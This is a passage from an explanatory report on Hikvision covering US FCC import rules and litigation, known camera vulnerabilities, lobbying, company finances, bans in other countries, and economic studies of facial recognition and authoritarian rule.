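Models that the FCC had approved before November 2022 stayed on sale. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, set out to close this gap in October 2025. He had already pressed the large online retailers, which removed several million listings for barred or unauthorised Chinese electronics, including Hikvision home cameras, according to Reuters' *US retailers pull Chinese electronics* (2025). On 28 October the commissioners voted 3–0 for a rule that lets the agency ban further imports and marketing of an approved device without revoking its approval, so owners can keep using it. The rule also bars new devices containing listed companies' modular transmitters, which are ready-made radio units that manufacturers build into other products (FCC, 2025).

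The FCC first used its power over older models on 26 June 2026, in a notice from its Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and its Office of Engineering and Technology. The resulting ban took effect on 16 July and applies to equipment that joined the Covered List in 2024 or earlier. For Hikvision, the ban has an exception based on how the equipment is used, so it does not end all of the company's imports, as some accounts have said. Element's *FCC Covered List*, a guide from a product-testing company, omits this exception and tells importers that such products may no longer be imported or marketed, which is true of Huawei's equipment but not of all Hikvision's.

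For Hikvision, the ban covers older models only when someone imports or markets them for public safety, government facilities or other national security purposes. Hikvision had asked for this reading, and the FCC accepted it as consistent with the statutes. A dealer may still import a 2021 model for a restaurant but not for a police station. The notice suspended the part on critical infrastructure because the FCC still had no definition of that term.

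At least 22 commenters sent the FCC versions of the same letter opposing the ban. One small firm reported that all its annual revenue came from Hikvision, and another dealer had $500,000 of Hikvision inventory. The FCC answered that security outweighed lost sales and that other suppliers were available. It refused to exempt spare parts or allow a phase-in period, which it feared would encourage importers to flood the market.

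A ban that depends on how a camera is used is difficult to enforce, because the same model can be installed in a restaurant or a police station and importers seldom know where it will end up. Cautious distributors may drop the brand entirely, which would give the order some of the effect of a total ban, as it has been misread.

The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) supplied the missing definition on 22 July. Critical infrastructure now means systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. For guidance, the FCC points to systems in the 16 sectors that help provide any of the 55 "national critical functions" on a government list. The FCC also dropped the words "connected to". Hikvision objected that the change made little practical difference and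 proposed a closed list of ten kinds of asset. The FCC refused because that list left out communications, health care, food and other sectors.

The new text is narrower, but a dealer still cannot be sure whether it covers an ordinary clinic or a food warehouse. Hikvision's complaint about vagueness is partly justified, even if its own list was too short.

The suspension was to end when the definition took effect. All the July rules except two requirements for online listings took effect together, and *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) gives the date as 13 October. It should therefore now be illegal to import or market older Hikvision models for guarding critical infrastructure. The FCC can also begin to review compliance plans, and an approved plan would let Hikvision market new models for ordinary uses again. Hikvision will probably have to rewrite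 its plan first, because the 2024 version relies on the list of ten that the FCC rejected.

The July order also tightened the rules on components and relabelling. A new device cannot be authorised if it contains a digital component from a listed company that could not have got the whole device approved. The FCC first applied this rule in October to two products with Huawei-made chips, not to Hikvision. From the first half of 2027, large online marketplaces will have to show the FCC identification number on many new listings for wireless devices. Buyers can use the number to look up who holds the approval, which should make some relabelled cameras easier to spot.

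### The case still before the court

Hikvision challenged the October 2025 rule on 3 December 2025, in case No. 25-1274. According to the FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026), the company's only argument is that the agency must base authorisation decisions on the risk of radio interference and may not consider national security. Dreid (2026) reports in *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says* that the company also argues Congress never authorised the FCC to remove approved equipment from the market.

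The government responded that Hikvision had no standing because the October rule only created a procedure and had not injured the company when it sued. It also argued that the 2024 judgment had already upheld authorisation rules based on national security, and that the Secure Equipment Act confirms the FCC's power. The FCC used the procedure against Hikvision's products in June, which makes the standing argument look more technical, but courts generally judge standing as of the day a case begins.

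The 2024 judgment concerned new authorisations, not the withdrawal of old ones, so it does not settle every question. Even so, Hikvision's broad claim that security is irrelevant is hard to reconcile with an act of Congress that orders the FCC to refuse equipment on security grounds. The court heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reported that the judges "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision. The court appears not to have issued a judgment by early December.

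### Flaws, back doors and the security case

The FCC rules depend on a finding of "unacceptable risk". The FCC took this finding from Congress, which had named Hikvision in 2018, rather than testing the company's cameras itself. The best public technical evidence of that risk is two serious vulnerabilities.

A researcher reported in March 2017 that many Hikvision cameras accepted a fixed code in place of a login. Anyone who could reach such a camera over a network could see its pictures and take control of it. The Department of Homeland Security gave the flaw the highest severity score, 10 out of 10. A second flaw was made public in September 2021. The cameras failed to check some of the text they received, so an attacker could insert commands and gain more control than the owner had. Hikvision issued corrected software both times, but many owners never installed it. In 2022 the security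 firm Cyfirma found more than 80,000 cameras that still had the 2021 flaw.

A flaw is a mistake, while a back door is a way in that someone built on purpose. Attackers can use both in the same way, and it is rarely possible to tell from the code whether the weakness was intended. The 2017 problem looks more like a back door, because someone had to deliberately add a fixed code that bypasses the login. But developers sometimes add such shortcuts for testing and forget to remove them, and a spy agency probably wouldn't want one that any stranger could use. The 2021 problem was a common type of programming error. Its discoverer, who writes as Watchful IP, said it was definitely not a back door ordered by the Chinese government, because nobody would build one that way.

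Hikvision denies ever putting back doors in its products and says it cannot access its customers' footage. No US agency has published evidence of a deliberate back door. Motorola Solutions, which sells competing cameras and joined the 2024 case on the FCC's side, argued that Chinese law can compel companies to add back doors. Its lawyer cited "both a public and confidential record" on this point, according to Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit Judges Appear Skeptical of Chinese Video Surveillance Manufacturers* (2023), but outsiders cannot assess the confidential part.

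The government's case against Hikvision is stronger without the claim of a hidden back door. The Chinese state controls Hikvision, which can use software updates to change what a camera does after installation. That is a good reason to keep its cameras out of military bases, even if the current code has no back door. It is a weaker reason to ban them from restaurants, where the footage is less useful to a foreign state, although hijacked cameras anywhere can be used to attack other networks. Keeping a camera off the internet removes much of the risk, but many small buyers don't do that.

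The FCC's rules may also make existing cameras less secure. Since July's order, companies on the Covered List have needed a new certification for any modification to any product. Element warns that the FCC's limits on changes to listed equipment could, as written, block security patches. The FCC has granted waivers for updates to drones and home routers but not for cameras, and it is now asking for comments on a wider exception. Devices already in use will need patches, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that backs tougher rules, counts thousands of authorised devices with listed companies' components still installed across the country.

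### Lobbying

Hikvision hired former US senators to represent it in Washington. The lobbying firm Mercury Public Affairs worked for it from 2018 with a team that included David Vitter, a Republican. Barbara Boxer, a Democrat, registered as a foreign agent for the company in January 2021 but dropped the work within days, after President Biden's inaugural committee returned her donation.

Lobbying did not stop Section 889, Hikvision's addition to the Entity List or the FCC's rules. It may have helped to hold off Treasury sanctions, but there is no public evidence either way. Lobbyists have also become harder for Hikvision to hire, because since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department may not contract with companies whose lobbyists also work for a firm on the Section 1260H list. A lobbyist who works for Hikvision therefore risks losing every defence contractor as a client.

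## Effects of the sanctions, exports and the debate on authoritarian AI

Hikvision is much larger than it was when the sanctions began. Its revenue grew by 86% between 2018 and 2025, and its profit by 25%.

| Period | Revenue (bn yuan) | Change | Net profit (bn yuan) | Change | Overseas share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 49.84 | +18.9% | 11.35 | +20.6% | 28.5% |
| 2019 | 57.66 | +15.7% | 12.41 | +9.4% | 28.2% |
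| 2022 | 83.17 | +2.1% | 12.84 | −23.6% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 92.50 | +3.5% | 11.98 | −15.1% | 28.1% |
| 2025 | 92.51 | +0.01% | 14.20 | +18.5% | 29.4% |
| January–September 2026 | 74.04 | +12.6% | 12.91 | +38.6% | Not given |

The 2025 figures come from Hikvision (2026), the company's results announcement, and the 2026 figures from Hikvision's *2026年三季度报告* (2026), its third-quarter report. The rest are from its annual reports. The overseas shares for 2018 and 2019 cover all foreign sales, but the later ones cover only the main business, which excludes newer lines such as home cameras and robots, so the true share has risen by more than the table shows.

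### What the accounts can and cannot show

The sanctions did not cripple Hikvision. It is harder to tell how much the company would have earned without them, because China's local governments ran short of money during the same period. Revenue grew by 28% in 2021, the second full year after the Entity List decision, and the slump came only in 2022. By then, local governments' income from land sales was falling with the property market, and they were paying for mass Covid testing. Revenue at Hikvision's public-services division, which sells to police forces and other government bodies in China, fell by nearly 30%, from about 19.2 billion yuan in 2021 to 13.5 billion in 2024.

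The 2025 accounts also suggest weakness at home. Overseas revenue from the main business rose by almost 5% that year, to 27.22 billion yuan, and revenue from the newer lines grew by 13%. The remaining revenue, mostly from the core business in China, fell by about a tenth. If foreign restrictions had been the main thing holding the company back, one would expect overseas sales to have done worse than domestic ones. But overseas sales might have grown faster without the bans. Hikvision credits emerging markets in particular for the growth, which is consistent with the company losing sales in richer countries and making them up elsewhere.

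Revenue was also flat in 2025 partly because Hikvision chose to put profitability ahead of sales growth, as it says it has done since mid-2024. In October 2026 it told investors that its main business was growing both in China and abroad. But its newer lines brought in 15.17 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 32.4% of revenue, according to Hikvision, and accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in revenue from a year earlier. Growth in total revenue is therefore a poor measure of how its security cameras are selling.

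### Replacing American chips

Before October 2019, Hikvision used Nvidia and Intel processors in its AI products, chips from the Californian company Ambarella in some cameras, and American hard drives in its recorders. It stocked up as the listing approached, and its inventories roughly doubled in 2019, to about 11 billion yuan. Most of its cameras already ran on chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, so losing American suppliers did not stop production.

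US restrictions on Huawei may have hurt Hikvision more than the sanctions on Hikvision itself. In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories that use American technology from making chips for Huawei. Huawei's chip designer HiSilicon, which supplied Hikvision, lost its main manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Hikvision turned to other Asian designers, such as Novatek in Taiwan and Fullhan in Shanghai. Hikvision's co-founder Gong Hongjia was an early investor in Fullhan. Hikvision could switch because its Entity List rule is looser than Huawei's and lets it buy a Taiwanese chip with little American content without a US licence.

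Ordinary cameras don't need the most advanced chips, which made this switch fairly easy. Servers that run large AI models are harder to supply. The China Project reported that Hikvision was still selling analysis servers with Nvidia processors years after the listing, but it is unclear whether these came from old stock, resellers or another source. Hikvision is stocking up again. Its operating cash flow fell by 47% in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because it spent more on inventory. The third-quarter report does not link this to sanctions, and expectations of strong sales or higher component prices could also explain it.

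Hikvision's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, shows no sign of a lasting burden from the replacement chips. It was about 45% in 2018, fell to 42% in 2022 and reached 49% in the third quarter of 2026. This is only rough evidence, because the product mix also changed over that time.

The US added Dahua to the Entity List on the same day as Hikvision, and Dahua's revenue also fell in 2022 and stagnated in 2024. Dahua relies more on foreign customers, who provide about half its sales. Even so, it sold its US business in 2024, while Hikvision has stayed in the US and fought the FCC in court. Both companies faced sanctions and weak Chinese demand, and either could equally explain their similar slumps.

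### Bans and exclusions outside the United States

Most other governments have acted on security grounds. Britain and Australia restricted government use of the equipment but did not stop private buyers. In November 2022 British ministers told departments to stop equipping sensitive sites with cameras from companies subject to China's National Intelligence Law. Australia's defence minister promised in February 2023 to remove Hikvision and Dahua equipment, after an opposition senator's survey found more than 900 of the companies' devices in federal buildings.

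India's rules could hurt Hikvision more than the American purchasing bans did, because they also cover cameras sold to shops and homes. India requires internet-connected cameras to pass government tests of their hardware and software, and manufacturers to disclose where key components come from. The last exemption for uncertified models ended on 1 April 2026. The rules don't name Hikvision, but Indian newspapers reported that officials were refusing to certify Chinese cameras and those with Chinese chips.

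On 27 June 2025, following a security review, Canada's cabinet ordered Hikvision's local subsidiary to cease operations and wind up within 120 days. Hikvision Canada had opened in 2015 but did not give the government the notice required of foreign investors until November 2024, after officials contacted it. On the same day as the order, the government barred federal bodies from buying or using Hikvision products. Pique Newsmagazine reported that the company "strongly" disagreed with the order, and the company went to court within two weeks. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), it argued that the review was unfair and that the order rested on incorrect assumptions.

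The Federal Court's *Public Order and Reasons* (2025) lays out the evidence on each side. The Canadian government argued that Hikvision's state ownership and China's intelligence laws could let Beijing exploit the company's technology and data, and that more sales would increase the risk of espionage. It also cited an Atlantic Council report that Hikvision is a "Tier One" partner of the software flaw database run by China's Ministry of State Security. A spy agency that learns of a flaw early can use it before owners install a fix. Hikvision answered that it had no access to customers' devices, that their video was encrypted, and that no foreign government had ever asked its Canadian subsidiary for user data. It added that closing the subsidiary would make cameras already in Canada less safe by leaving them without support.

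Hikvision wanted the order suspended until the court could rule on it. It had to show that the case raised a serious issue, that it would suffer irreparable harm, and that a refusal would harm it more than a suspension would harm the public. The government conceded a serious issue and some irreparable harm. But Justice Angela Furlanetto refused the suspension in September 2025 because she found that the security risk from further sales outweighed the commercial losses. She also held that Hikvision had "unclean hands" after notifying the government nine years late.

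Her decision does not prove the espionage claim, though it is sometimes taken as proof. She accepted third-party reports as sufficient for a preliminary motion and declined to reassess the merits of the order. No court appears to have ruled on those merits by early December 2026. Human rights were not among the government's reasons for the order.

Human rights concerns prompted action against Hikvision in Brussels and Oslo. The European Parliament had used the company's thermal cameras to check visitors for fever during the pandemic. In April 2021, its members voted to remove the cameras, citing an unacceptable risk that Hikvision was contributing to serious abuses in Xinjiang, and the Parliament took them down.

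In 2020, Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded Hikvision's shares on the advice of its Council on Ethics. The council considers whether there is an unacceptable risk that a company contributes to serious human rights violations, now or in future. It does not have to prove that the company has broken the law or meant harm. The length of the Xinjiang police contracts was therefore an important factor in its advice. Hikvision's own review concentrated on intent, which the council's test does not require. Under this test, the case for exclusion could also weaken once a company leaves the projects, as Hikvision did in 2024.

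### Russia and the West Bank

Hikvision kept selling in Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency put it on a list of "international sponsors of war" in 2023. The list was meant to shame companies and carried no legal penalty, and Kyiv discontinued it the next year. China has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so a Chinese company can generally sell cameras in Russia legally unless they contain parts covered by Western export controls. The sales show that Hikvision puts commerce ahead of Western opinion, but not that the Russian army or police bought any particular camera.

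Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Israeli forces in Hebron, in the West Bank, were using a facial-recognition system called Red Wolf to decide which Palestinians could pass checkpoints. In occupied East Jerusalem, its researchers found Hikvision cameras in residential areas and on military infrastructure, along with cameras from the Dutch company TKH Security. Some of the Hikvision models could connect to outside facial-recognition software, but Amnesty could not confirm that any were connected to the Israeli systems.

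### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

Cases like these cannot show whether surveillance strengthens a government, because nobody can observe the same city without the cameras. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt to measure this. It combines 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

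The economists first tested whether unrest leads to purchases by comparing each prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as a growing economy, might drive both, they repeated the analysis using only the unrest that could be predicted from local weather on days of protest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

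It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make the technology look as if it causes protest. Beraja and his co-authors asked instead whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets has less effect where the police already own more facial recognition. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock)

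All quantities are in standard deviations. The estimates are about 0.92 for β₂ and about −0.23 for β₃. Favourable weather thus raises unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of facial recognition, but by only 0.69, a quarter less, in one whose stock is one standard deviation higher. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local government.

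High-resolution cameras alone did not detectably reduce unrest, but police stocks of cameras and facial recognition together cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. If that is right, the cameras' political value comes from the analysis of their footage, and Hikvision sells both the cameras and the software for that analysis.

The evidence that purchases suppress unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest prompts them. In the simplest version of the model, β₃, the coefficient that measures suppression, is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches 5% with fuller controls. The data also cover only unrest that news media reported. If police with better tools break up gatherings before journalists hear of them, or if censorship is stricter where surveillance is denser, the estimate will overstate or otherwise distort the effect. The economists reply that Chinese censors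 have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that their results are similar for protests, demands and threats.

The study covers an industry of 7,837 companies, including Hikvision, and its estimates are not specific to Hikvision's products. The estimates also represent Xinjiang poorly, because the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of the security contracts there.

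The same contracts also helped the companies that sold the technology. Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49%. Many of these products were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call this a mutually reinforcing relationship between autocracy and innovation, though they do not argue that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

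### Who imports the technology

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) tracks the exports using 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, collected from company announcements, news reports and an earlier Carnegie Endowment survey. It then focuses on the 100 largest economies. China had 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57.

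China's surveillance AI deals split almost evenly between mature democracies and other states. A political bias appears only when these deals are compared with China's exports of other advanced goods, such as robots and lasers, which it sells about equally to both groups. Relative to those goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports had no such bias.

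The timing of imports is better evidence of motive. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. The economists found no sign that imports rose before the unrest did. They also found no such link in mature democracies, or for surveillance AI from the United States.

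Countries that bought the cameras during unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the cameras caused this. They think it more likely that governments increasing their control take several measures at once, including buying Chinese weapons. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most during unrest, only one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. The difference is large, but it is based on only 44 countries.

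Data on announced deals cover large government systems better than they cover most of what Hikvision exports. Companies publicise big city projects, but Hikvision sells mostly through distributors, so a shopkeeper's cameras or a small police order may never appear in the data.

Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined newer uses of AI in China in *The party's AI*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. They used procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements to trace AI through policing, courts and prisons, including systems that recommend sentences. They also found that the state is developing tools to monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, because commercial models handle them poorly. They single out iFlyTek, a speech-technology company, rather than Hikvision, as a supplier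 of language models for criminal justice. Their documents show what officials want and are buying but, unlike *AI-tocracy*, do not measure whether the technology makes repression more effective.

### The argument over exports and sanctions

People who believe that the exports spread authoritarian practice can cite all three studies. Chinese police purchases fund better products, the companies sell them abroad, and governments facing protests buy them. The buyer gets a system designed for a police force that answers to a ruling party, often with training and maintenance from the seller. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) point out that facial recognition also benefits consumers and companies, and want regulation that lets it spread without helping autocrats. Members of the Australian institute go further in The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, arguing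 that AI safety should include protection from governments as well as from faulty chatbots.

The rival view is that the buyer's laws matter more than the seller's nationality. Democracies have bought the same cameras in large numbers without becoming police states, and the export study found no decline in elections when mature democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI. When autocracies and weak democracies bought American technology during unrest, their institutions declined about as much as when they bought Chinese technology, although that estimate is less certain. A government that wants to watch its opponents can also find another supplier, as the Dutch cameras in East Jerusalem suggest. This is a strong argument against assuming that Hikvision cameras spread Chinese politics. It is a weaker defence of the seller, because a company can usually tell when a customer is a police force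 that is rounding people up, and it can refuse the order.

Sceptics of sanctions say that they raise a company's costs without changing its conduct. The recovery in Hikvision's profits suggests that the costs have been bearable. Its record on conduct is mixed. Hikvision says it has dropped ethnic labels, and it left the Xinjiang contracts in 2024. Foreign pressure may well have contributed, since customers abroad provide more than a quarter of its revenue. But the exit came five years after the Entity List decision, and Hikvision's cameras still appear in Chinese police tenders and in Russian shops. A ban meant to keep cameras out of a ministry also needs a different test from one meant to protect Uyghurs, because the first succeeds when the cameras are gone, whatever Hikvision does elsewhere.

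Beijing says that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back successful Chinese companies. Hikvision similarly said that the Canadian order appeared to reflect where its parent company is based rather than the security of its products. Its *2026 Half Year Report* (2026) lists "unilateralism and trade protectionism" among the risks to its business. These criticisms have some merit. The Canadian case rests on ownership, Chinese law and forecasts of risk, and no government has published proof that Hikvision passed foreign footage to Chinese intelligence. India's border disputes with China and America's trade war also suggest that these governments did not base their policies on technical security concerns alone.

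The argument that measures against Hikvision are politically motivated is weaker for those based on human rights. Norway has no camera industry to protect from Hikvision, and its Council on Ethics relied on contracts that the company acknowledges. A government with mixed motives can still be right about the facts, so Hikvision needs to address the contracts separately.
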